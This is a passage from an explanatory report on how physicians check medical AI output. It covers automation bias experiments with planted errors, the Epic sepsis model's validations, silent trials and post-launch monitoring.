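Physicians can also underrate a good AI. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI was better than 78 percent of the radiologists on a standard measure of how well a reader separates sick patients from healthy ones. But its help did not make them more accurate on average, because they gave its output too little weight. Help worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI's confidence was high, and it made the radiologists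 worse when the AI's confidence was low.

Rajpurkar's proposed remedy is less collaboration between radiologists and AI. The AI would read the X-rays it can classify with confidence, and radiologists would read the rest, seeing the AI's reading only when they were unsure themselves. Radiologists would then not have to choose between two answers in every case, but no physician would review some of the X-rays, as with Oxipit's software.

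### Ten quiet minutes with a written case

Almost all of these results come from physicians reading about patients, so Wachter's objection about curated facts applies, because another clinician had already gathered and recorded what the AI read. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their trial took history-taking, examination and the choice of tests for granted. They add that LLMs may have a further advantage because their training text often includes tidy cases like these.

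allenlimd quotes a similar warning from the Science paper, that such tests may overstate how well AI performs on the "messy" data of ordinary practice. The emergency records in Boston were messier than the written cases. But they were still records that nurses and physicians had made.

Physicians in the trials were also under unusually little time pressure. They spent about 9 minutes on each case in the 2024 trial, around 11 in Everett's, and more than 13 when they used GPT-4 for management, with no other patients waiting. The family physician in the previous section had one minute for each output. A physician and AI that together gain 10 points in ten minutes may gain much less in one, or the physician may accept whatever the AI suggests and so do about as well as the AI alone.

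Other features of the trials probably made physicians working with AI perform worse than they could. In the 2024 trial, 14 of the 50 physicians had used an LLM once or never, and the researchers deliberately gave little training because hospitals give little. The volunteers in Everett's trial had more experience, and they were probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues, since they had signed up to try it. None of the trials followed physicians through months of daily use, during which they might learn when to trust the AI or might stop checking it.

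The models keep changing as well. Most of the evidence on physicians paired with AI comes from studies of GPT-4, which was already out of date when Everett's results appeared in 2026. A stronger model raises the score that the pair has to beat, and it leaves the physician with fewer errors to correct and less practice at spotting them. But its output may also include clearer explanations or useful questions for the physician. Researchers can guess at the net effect, but they have to test each new combination of physician, software and task to know it.

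### Better plans in Kenya, but no clear fall in treatment failure

Even a flawless trial with written cases cannot measure whether patients get better, which is what matters to them. In the Kenyan primary care trial described earlier, which involved real patients, clinicians with an LLM's advice recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failure did not fall significantly.

A more accurate diagnosis doesn't always improve a patient's health. It has to change the treatment, and often it doesn't, because two similar infections may call for the same drug or for none. The clinic also has to have the right drug or test, and the patient has to be able to pay for it and take any drug as instructed. Many people who visit a primary care clinic would have recovered anyway, so when an LLM suggests a more precise diagnosis for a cold, for example, it improves the record but doesn't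 help the patient recover.

Graders who read clinicians' notes can mistake better documentation for better care. If a clinician makes the right decision but records it badly, an LLM that prompts her to record it properly will improve her grade without changing the patient's care.

A real benefit can also be too small for a trial to detect. In an invented example, treatment fails in 40 of every 1,000 patients, but a mistaken diagnosis or plan causes only 10 of those failures. The other 30 patients have an infection that resists the drug, stop taking it too soon, or get worse for reasons nobody could have foreseen. If the LLM prevented 3 of the 10 avoidable failures, the rate would fall from 40 to 37 per 1,000. A trial would need about 65,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

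Despite the Kenyan result, the LLM might have helped some patients by preventing a few serious failures, which would be hard to detect among thousands of minor illnesses. But people who want clinics to pay for such tools still have to show that patients benefit.

A trial could look for a benefit in patients for whom diagnosis matters more, such as those with chest pain or children with a high fever, because a missed heart attack or case of meningitis can kill. These missed diagnoses are rare too, so the trial would have to be about as large as Sweden's MASAI trial of AI in breast screening, which enrolled more than 100,000 women.

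## Whether physicians notice when the AI is wrong

In the invented example of 100 cases, the AI was wrong on ten that the physician would have answered correctly alone, and she kept her correct answer on nine of them. Real physicians may keep fewer. When researchers deliberately gave physicians wrong advice, many followed it, apparently even on cases they could have solved alone.

This is automation bias, which *Augmentation or erosion?* traces to research on aviation. It takes two forms. A radiologist may act on something the software has flagged wrongly, or she may stop searching a scan too soon because the software has flagged nothing. AHRQ notes that people over-rely on automation more when they are short of time or overloaded, as many physicians are at work.

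Physicians also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies warn about both automation bias and algorithm aversion. The same physician can make both mistakes. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) argues that physicians often dismiss correct suggestions in favor of their first impression and accept wrong ones that fit it. A physician who does this gets little from the AI except more confidence in her first impression, and she does little to scrutinize the AI's errors.

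### Wrong suggestions on scans

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. They used the BI-RADS scale, which runs from normal to highly suspicious. The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

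| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was correct | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are very large, but they don't measure only the harm from wrong suggestions. The table compares bad advice with good advice, so part of each drop is the loss of useful help. The system was also a simulation that gave wrong advice on 30 percent of the later mammograms, and a hospital would probably stop using software with that error rate.

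In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with sudden respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They were 73.0 percent accurate without AI. Compared with that baseline, their accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points with a reasonably accurate AI model and fell by 11.3 points with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or older, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. On these figures, the gain from about four cases with the accurate model would offset the loss from one case with the biased model.

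Experience offers some protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3 percent of readings, down from 63.3 percent without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3 percent of readings both with and without AI. Nine readers are too few to show that experts are immune to the AI's mistakes, and the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were not. The problem also predates modern AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites work from 2004 in which experienced physicians failed to overrule between 33 and 48 percent of the wrong advice they received on mammograms.

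A physician who changes her answer to match the AI's may still be thinking for herself. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents gave their reasons for changing a grade after seeing the AI's output. They said they had overlooked a finding about as often as they cited greater trust in the AI. But when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, which had made them surer of a grade without drawing their attention to anything new in the image.

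### A heart-sound AI that stopped working

These experiments mixed wrong answers in with right ones. A hospital also needs to know whether physicians would notice if a working system began to fail. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with recorded heart sounds. Its 48 participants classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told them that the AI was 96 percent accurate, but had edited its answers by hand so that it was right 90 percent of the time in the first block, 60 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and never in the fourth. In the last block, the sound wave shown on screen also came from a different recording, as a further clue that the system was malfunctioning.

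The participants' accuracy fell from 81.5 percent in the first block to 58.3 percent in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so 58.3 percent is also how often they overruled it. They could have scored 50 percent by guessing. They did worse than the AI alone in the first block and better than it in the other three, though in those three they did worse than physicians who had not yet seen its answers. Afterwards, only 12.5 percent mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly, 37.5 percent said it had, which is the figure Neely cites.

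The participants had good reason to trust the AI at first. Suppose a physician classifies 80 percent of heart sounds correctly, an AI classifies 96 percent correctly, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right about 86 percent of the time, so the physician should usually accept its answer. If the AI is actually correct only 60 percent of the time, the physician is right in about 73 percent of their disagreements and should usually keep their own answer.

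To know when to stop deferring to the AI, she has to notice that it has become less accurate. Nobody tells her which answers are correct, so her main evidence is how often she and the AI disagree. The table shows how many disagreements this hypothetical physician could expect.

| AI accuracy | Expected disagreements in 10 sounds |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6 |
| 60% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
| 0% | 8.0 |

If disagreements rose from about three in ten to four or five, a participant could easily blame a few difficult recordings. A rise to eight in ten should be much harder to miss, yet most participants did not report that the AI had got worse.

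One explanation is that the participants doubted themselves rather than the AI. Half of them classified each sound before they saw the AI's answer. These first answers stayed equally accurate throughout, but the participants' confidence in them fell, and fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96 percent led people to question their own judgment.

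The experiment has limits. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students, although the researchers found that experience did not affect the results. The participants had no patient to examine and no other test results, either of which might have exposed an error. But other conditions in a clinic may make errors harder to notice, because physicians have more distractions and real malfunctions are often subtler than an AI getting everything wrong.

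Physicians may not notice that an AI is wrong even when they see what happens to their patients, as they would in a clinic. DHInsights reports two experiments in which an AI wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those who would respond well to a treatment and those who would not. Physicians treated the patients and saw who recovered. The results should have shown them that the two groups responded alike, but they continued to rely on the classification. In the second experiment, the treatment had no effect, and the physicians missed that too. They did about as well as lay people had in an earlier version of the study. Viñas, one of the researchers, attributes the physicians' errors partly to a causal illusion, the mistaken belief that one event causes another.

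### Planted errors and natural ones

Training in the use of AI doesn't seem to remove automation bias. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomized trial with ChatGPT-4o, which led to the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The physicians, who had all been trained in AI, worked through six cases and could choose whether to consult the LLM. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in ChatGPT's advice on three of the cases. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, these physicians averaged 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for those who received advice without errors. They also chose the correct leading diagnosis less often, by 18.3 percentage points. The raw gap in average scores is 11.6 points, but the newsletter puts the overall loss at 14, presumably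 after statistical adjustment.

That gap is an average over all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three cases with planted errors, the physicians scored about 23 points lower on those. As in Dratsch's experiment, though, the comparison is with getting good advice, not with working alone.

A trial in lung pathology seems much more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight pathologists to diagnose 658 cases from tissue slides, once with an AI called PulmoFoundation and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The pathologists' accuracy was 83.2 percent alone and 91.7 percent with the AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 pairs of readings, and only 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm, in which a pathologist who had been right alone adopted the AI's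 wrong answer.

| Final diagnosis when the AI was wrong | Readings |
|---|---|
| Correct | 26 |
| Same as the AI's, and the pathologist was also wrong alone | 81 |
| Same as the AI's, but the pathologist was right alone | 12 |
| Wrong in some other way | 1 |
| Total | 120 |

The 12 harmful readings were only 0.2 percent of the 5,264, partly because the AI seldom gave a wrong answer for the pathologists to adopt. The table shows that, working alone, the pathologists were right in at most 39 of the 120 readings where the AI was wrong. With the AI, they lost 12 of those correct answers, or at least three in ten, far more than the one in ten that the physician lost in the invented example.

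*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a study of breast imaging, defines automation bias differently, as any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion. By that definition, the pathologists showed automation bias in 93 of 120 readings, or 77.5 percent. That is close to the rate in Dratsch's experiment, where inexperienced radiologists misgraded about 80 percent of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

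That definition is too broad, since a pathologist who makes the same mistake alone hasn't been misled. But some of the 12 readings that met the strict definition may also reflect ordinary inconsistency. People don't always give the same answer twice, and another 20 readings went from right to wrong without meeting that definition.

The experiments differ most in the kind of error. Dratsch, Jabbour and Qazi and their colleagues chose what the AI would get wrong, so they could put a wrong answer on a case that most physicians would have solved. PulmoFoundation made its own mistakes, mostly on cases that the pathologists also got wrong. Such errors do less additional harm, because the patient would often have been misdiagnosed anyway. But the pathologist is also a poor safeguard against them, because she finds the same cases difficult. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging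 Reporting* (2026) mentions another pathology study with this pattern, in which an AI improved results overall but misled readers on hard cases.

Experiments with planted errors are therefore a better guide to what happens when a system breaks, or meets patients unlike those in its training data, and makes mistakes that a physician could have avoided. For routine use of a working system, the pathology trial is more informative, but its evidence is still limited. All eight pathologists read the same cases, so if they all saw the same AI answers, the 120 readings come from only 15 cases. PulmoFoundation's developers also ran the trial themselves.

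### When checking does more good than harm

Pathologists in Guo's trial also made the opposite mistake, giving a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right, and this was much more common. The AI was right in 97.7 percent of readings, but the pathologists using it were right in only 91.7 percent. They gave a wrong diagnosis roughly 350 times when the AI was right, and reached the correct one 26 times when it was wrong.

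The earlier formula for when review helps used a single catch rate. In practice, catching an error takes two steps, because a physician who sees that the AI's diagnosis can't be right may replace it with another wrong one:

catch rate = share of errors noticed × share of those corrected

Suppose a physician notices half of the AI's errors and corrects 80 percent of those, which gives a catch rate of 40 percent. She also wrongly overrides 3 percent of its correct outputs. These rates are invented for illustration. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases, assuming all errors do equal harm.

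| AI error rate | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Net effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 27 | gain of 1.3 percentage points |
| 7% | 28 | 28 | about zero |
| 2% | 8 | 29 | loss of 2.1 percentage points |

The break-even point is an AI error rate of just under 7 percent.

Errors rarely do equal harm, however. Suppose leaving an AI error in place is five times as bad as spoiling a correct answer, perhaps because the AI's errors are missed cancers and the physician's mistaken overrides lead only to extra scans. At an AI error rate of 2 percent, the 8 corrected errors count as 40, against 29 spoiled answers, so review is worthwhile again. The break-even error rate falls to about 1.5 percent.

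This weighting is fair only if the physician's mistakes are the milder ones. If she overrides a correct warning of cancer, the patient is no better off than if the AI had missed the cancer. A hospital that wants to justify review this way could let physicians add tests and diagnoses freely, but ask for a second opinion before anyone dismisses a warning.

In the pathology trial, pathologists reached the correct diagnosis in about 22 percent of the readings in which the AI was wrong, and a wrong one in about 7 percent of those in which it was right. At those rates, giving pathologists the final say would produce fewer errors than the AI alone only if the AI erred in more than about 24 percent of cases. The AI's error rate was 2.3 percent, so the pathologists' final say would do more good than harm only if leaving an AI error in place were at least 13 times as bad as replacing a correct answer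 with a wrong one.

An error rate of 24 percent is plausible for some tasks. Guo and colleagues also used PulmoFoundation to predict, from a slide of the main tumor, whether lung cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Its predictions were wrong for 103 of 386 patients (27 percent), mostly because it predicted spread that had not occurred. The pathologists did not take part in that task, and they might have trusted the AI less if they had. Still, the comparison suggests that a hospital should decide on physician review separately for each task, even when a single product performs them all.

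### Answering before the AI does

Researchers have proposed several ways to help physicians notice more errors without rejecting more good advice. The most popular is cognitive forcing, in which the physician answers before seeing the AI's answer. Schlicker and colleagues had half of their participants work this way, but it did not improve accuracy overall, as they had expected it to. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, participants who answered first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first.

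This result is surprising, but the study was small and the mismatched pictures in that block may have contributed, so it doesn't establish that thinking first makes physicians more gullible. Everett's trial, in which the AI was usually right, also did not find an advantage for physicians who answered first. Neither result supports relying on having physicians answer first to catch errors.

With cognitive forcing, though, participants' first answers stayed as accurate as before while the AI was failing, but their accuracy fell when they revised those answers. A hospital that kept each physician's first answer would have an independent opinion to compare with the AI's, even if the physician later changed her mind.

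### Explanations and warning lights

Regulators have often asked for AI that explains its output, so that physicians can spot faulty reasoning. In Jabbour's experiment, half of the clinicians saw a heatmap marking the areas of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the model. For the model that associated old age with pneumonia, the heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia, so the clinicians should have been able to see that something was wrong. The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points with the heatmaps and 11.3 points without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The data don't rule out a modest benefit from the heatmaps, of up to about 7 points.

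Jabbour told her university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output but not how they influenced it, so a physician who sees a highlighted lung may come up with their own sensible reason for the highlighting.

Later research on imaging has not been much more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction and 88.5 percent with an explanation added. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. Explanations did improve accuracy in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), but the researchers tested only correct advice.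 Explanations that make people more likely to accept correct advice might also make them more likely to accept wrong advice, so this study can't show whether explanations help people catch errors.

There is better support for showing physicians how reliable each answer is. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians advice about chest X-rays, some of it inaccurate. They later wrote in *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* that the physicians had not filtered out the inaccurate advice effectively, and they called for better ways to communicate uncertainty. According to The ASCO Post's *AI based decision support systems for mammography*, Dratsch likewise wants systems to show the probability of each output and wants radiologists to feel accountable for their own decisions.

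Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives an example of what a physician can miss when the AI's confidence isn't displayed. An AI examining bone marrow might give a 52 percent probability that a cell is a plasma cell, the type that matters in the blood cancer myeloma, and 48 percent that it is something else. If the screen shows only "plasma cell", the pathologist can't tell that the AI was nearly undecided. But showing the probability helps only if it is accurate, and Gitau notes that modern image classifiers tend to be overconfident. A physician who sees "97 percent" next to a wrong answer may be less likely to question it than if she had seen no number.

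Some of Qazi's team have since tested a display that doesn't depend on the AI's own confidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, its advice contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

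This is the best evidence so far for any of these designs, but the warning came from other LLMs rather than from the physicians. Three LLMs from different developers rated each recommendation, and the traffic light displayed their average rating. The trial therefore shows that physicians can make good use of a second automated check. They would get no warning of a mistake that all the LLMs shared, and a green light might make them less careful. The physicians also saw both kinds of information together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

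### A second reader

A hospital could also ask a second physician to check the case. None of these experiments tested whether a second reader catches AI errors that the first one missed, but the pathology trial suggests that a second reader who also uses the AI may miss them too. PulmoFoundation raised agreement among the pathologists from 0.55 to 0.76, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This helps when the AI is right, but when it is wrong, two pathologists who have both seen its answer are more likely to make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation. If each pathologist independently adopted a wrong AI answer 77.5 percent of the time, both would adopt it 60 percent of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, since the same cases tend to mislead everyone. A second reader is a better check if she reads the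 case without the AI.

Guo and colleagues propose that one pathologist sign off a case without a colleague's review when the AI, PulmoFoundation, is highly confident that the sample is malignant. In their study of consecutive patients, this would have applied to 68.8 percent of biopsies and 83.0 percent of the samples that surgeons send for a quick reading during an operation. The AI's high-confidence results were correct for all of those biopsies and for 99.1 percent of those surgical samples.

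The biopsy figure comes from about 172 cases, and even with no errors among them, the true error rate could be nearly 2 percent. The researchers also chose the confidence cutoffs using the same patients on whom they report the results, so the cutoffs will probably perform worse on new patients. The plan would remove the second reader from exactly the cases in which the first pathologist sees a confident AI answer.

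### Looking only at disagreements

The physician and the AI could also read each case separately, with a colleague examining only the cases on which they differ. In the invented example of 100 cases, the colleague would examine 32. This design would make use of accurate first answers like those the heart-sound participants gave and then abandoned, because someone else would settle the disagreement. It would also spare a physician from justifying an override alone. Gitau similarly suggests that the software should make disagreeing easy and require explicit, documented confirmation before an AI recommendation enters the record. Gitau supports this suggestion only with argument, and no trial described here has tested it.

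The method can't catch mistakes that the physician and the AI share. In the pathology trial, pathologists working alone were also wrong in at least 81 of the 120 readings in which the AI was wrong. If a question has only two possible answers, such as benign or malignant, a physician and an AI that are both wrong will agree, and nobody would look at the case again. A colleague could reread a random sample of the cases on which they agree, which would at least show how common such errors are.

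The method also takes more of the first physician's time than approving an AI's answer does, because she has to read every case properly. The pathologists spent a median of 95 seconds per reading without the AI and 76 seconds with it, so a clinic that gave up this saving would need about a quarter more reading time, plus the colleague's time.

Whichever design a hospital chooses, it could measure how well its own physicians check. Neely proposes mixing known errors into reviewers' cases and counting how many they catch. If a hospital planted 100 errors and its physicians caught 60, it would know their catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. It would also need to count how often they overrode correct answers, since a physician who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The planted errors would have to be in practice cases, or someone would have to remove them before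 they affected a patient. Physicians who knew about the test would probably check more carefully than usual, so the test might overstate how well they usually check, but their patients would benefit from the extra care.

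## How a system's weaknesses can be found early

Planted errors show how well physicians check an AI, but not how often the AI is wrong. A single physician sees too few cases to judge that reliably. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year with an AI's help, and 6 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer. That makes about 30 cancers a year. An AI with 90 percent sensitivity would miss three of them on average, and one whose sensitivity had fallen to 80 percent would miss six. But an AI still at 90 percent would miss six or more by chance in about one year in 14. The radiologist also can't count the cancers that both she and the AI missed until they are diagnosed later.

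If her hospital pools the results of ten such radiologists, it has 300 cancers and needs to distinguish about 30 misses from about 60, a difference that chance will almost never produce. Pooling matters even more when a fault affects only one scanner or one group of patients, because a single radiologist may see only two or three of those cancers in a year.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and prompt treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic had developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

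*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The researchers described this as the first independent validation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

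At Michigan's threshold, the model's sensitivity was 33 percent and its specificity 83 percent. It therefore missed about 1,700 of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis and raised about 6,100 false alarms. Only 12 percent of its flags were correct. Of the hospitalizations it did not flag, 95 percent were free of sepsis, slightly more than the 93 percent of all hospitalizations that were.

Physicians at these hospitals could easily have overlooked the problem. They would have seen many false alarms, but even a good detector raises many when a disease is uncommon. The missed cases produced no alert, so nothing drew attention to the software. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a physician already suspected an infection, and the alert would then have looked like confirmation to that physician.

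In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. A developer's figure can therefore be correct without measuring what the hospital needs to know.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which addressed earlier concerns about the model's methods and lets each hospital retune it on local records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The AUC ranged across the systems from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but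 more than 100 organizations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan results.

### Testing on the hospital's own records

Before launch, a hospital can run the software on its past records and compare the output with what physicians later found. The comparison shows whether the developer's accuracy figures hold for local patients and which threshold suits them. In the 2026 validation, the software caught 60 percent of sepsis cases at a threshold of 14 at Michigan and at a threshold of 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, the higher threshold alone would have caused it to miss more cases.

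A local test can also show which patients the software can't assess. Epic advises against relying on the new version's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 9.8 percent of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1 percent at Michigan. The published AUC for Michigan doesn't measure how well the software would work for them.

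Old records also show only the disease that somebody recognized. In this study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If everyone overlooked a patient's sepsis, the patient counted as not having it, and the model was scored as correct for not raising an alert. A test on old records therefore can't reveal the errors that the software shares with the hospital's physicians.

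### Running silently beside normal care

In a silent trial, the software analyzes data from current patients, but nobody treating them sees the output. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, such a trial captures the real mix of patients and the variation in equipment, which past data may not.

Running the system silently also keeps its alerts from affecting the results. When alerts are live, a physician who sees one may order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders can make the patient meet the definition of sepsis, so the alert looks correct partly because the physician saw it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, although sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched to the new version.

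A silent run of the second version of Epic's sepsis model exposed a failure in its alerts. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals in 2024. The model did well by the usual method, which gives each hospital stay one result. Its AUC was 0.86, and it produced about six false alerts for every true one.

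But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and physicians have to respond to alerts as they come. Tuttle and colleagues therefore checked hour by hour whether a patient's recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first, to spare staff repeated interruptions. When the researchers simulated this, the AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alerts had muted later true ones.

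The usual method overstates the model's performance because it takes only the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis begins and ignores any false alerts earlier in the patient's stay. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home within hours, which leaves less time for false alerts.

The evidence is one preprint from one regional system, and the Boston hospitals had not retuned the model. Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual scores, and their retuned models reached 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. Retuning may explain some of the difference, and the methods of calculation also differed. Even so, the Boston researchers found the problem before the alerts could distract any physicians.

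A silent trial can't show what physicians will do with the AI's output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* evaluated chest X-ray software in the UK's National Health Service. The researchers hid the software's results from radiologists, which removed the risk of automation bias but also meant they couldn't measure it.

Silent trials vary in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found 75 of them from 2015 to 2025 but no formal guidelines for running one. Most of the trials reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer described checking the outputs against patients' actual condition.

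### Results by patient group

Software can work well on average but badly for a particular group. Tuttle and colleagues broke down their results by age, using the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

| Age | Stays with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35.2% | 99.2% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 58.9% | 91.1% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67.1% | 67.8% |
| All patients | 3.3% | 62.0% | 87.6% |

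The model missed nearly two-thirds of sepsis cases in the youngest patients and raised a false alarm for nearly a third of the oldest patients who didn't have sepsis. A hospital could set a lower threshold for the youngest patients and a higher one for the oldest, though it would then catch fewer cases among the oldest.

Such results are uncertain when the group is small. Only 54 of the youngest patients' stays involved sepsis, so the true sensitivity for them could plausibly be from about 24 to 49 percent. A hospital also can't check how well the system works for a group that its records don't identify.

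Performance at the Boston hospitals was similar across racial groups, and Wong and colleagues found no major differences by race beyond those that tracked how common sepsis was in each group. These findings are reassuring only if physicians recognized sepsis equally well in every group. If they overlooked it more often in one group, the patients they missed would be counted as not having sepsis, and the software would look fairer than it was.

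### A controlled trial

None of these tests shows whether patients fare better. To find out, researchers have to randomly assign patients or clinicians to care with or without the AI and compare the outcomes. The results of such a trial reflect every step from the AI's output to the patient's outcome, including whether physicians ignore good alerts or follow bad ones. The Kenyan trial found that better treatment plans did not clearly reduce treatment failure, which a silent run could not have shown.

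*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials, and 81 percent of them reported a positive main result. That share is high enough to suggest publication bias.

Trials are expensive, as *AI as an intervention* notes when it recommends silent trials as preparation. They are also usually too small to detect rare harms. Each trial tests one version of the software in particular hospitals, so after an update, a hospital may have good evidence only about a version it no longer uses.

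### What to track after launch

Software that passed every test can still get worse through drift, a change in patients, equipment or practice. Inputs are the quickest thing to track, because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis. With Epic's second version, a hospital could track the share of new patients who have a blood count within the first hour. If the laboratory slowed down, the hospital could see that share fall the same day and know that more patients had no reliable score.

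A hospital can also count a model's alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted them before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. A jump in alerts could mean that patients are sicker or that the model is flagging a new illness as sepsis, so staff have to review individual cases to find out which. Counts can also stay steady while accuracy falls. For example, a new virus that causes fever and a fast pulse could trigger false sepsis alerts, but the total might barely change if hospitals were admitting fewer patients with other conditions.

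Override rates are easy to misread. In this invented example, the rate falls from 78 to 49 per 1,000 outputs for two very different reasons.

| Per 1,000 outputs | At launch | Better software | Less scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Errors that physicians override | 60 | 30 | 35 |
| Correct outputs that they override | 18 | 19 | 14 |
| Total overrides | 78 | 49 | 49 |
| Errors that get through | 40 | 20 | 65 |

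A manager who sees only the total can't tell whether the number of errors reaching patients has halved or risen by more than half. To find out, the hospital could have someone reread a random sample of cases in which physicians accepted the AI's answer, without seeing that answer, or plant known errors as Neely suggests.

Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, such as software that attaches a result to the wrong patient. But staff have to notice an error and connect it to the software before they can report it. Most of the 1,700 missed cases at Michigan would have looked like ordinary late diagnoses. A lack of reports is therefore very weak evidence that a system is safe.

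### How many cancers it takes to see a decline

Outcomes are the best measure, but they are slow. Take a breast screening program whose AI had a sensitivity of 90 percent at launch. The program wants to know if it falls to 80 percent. It accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, in a two-sided test, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of that size. The number of cancers it needs is

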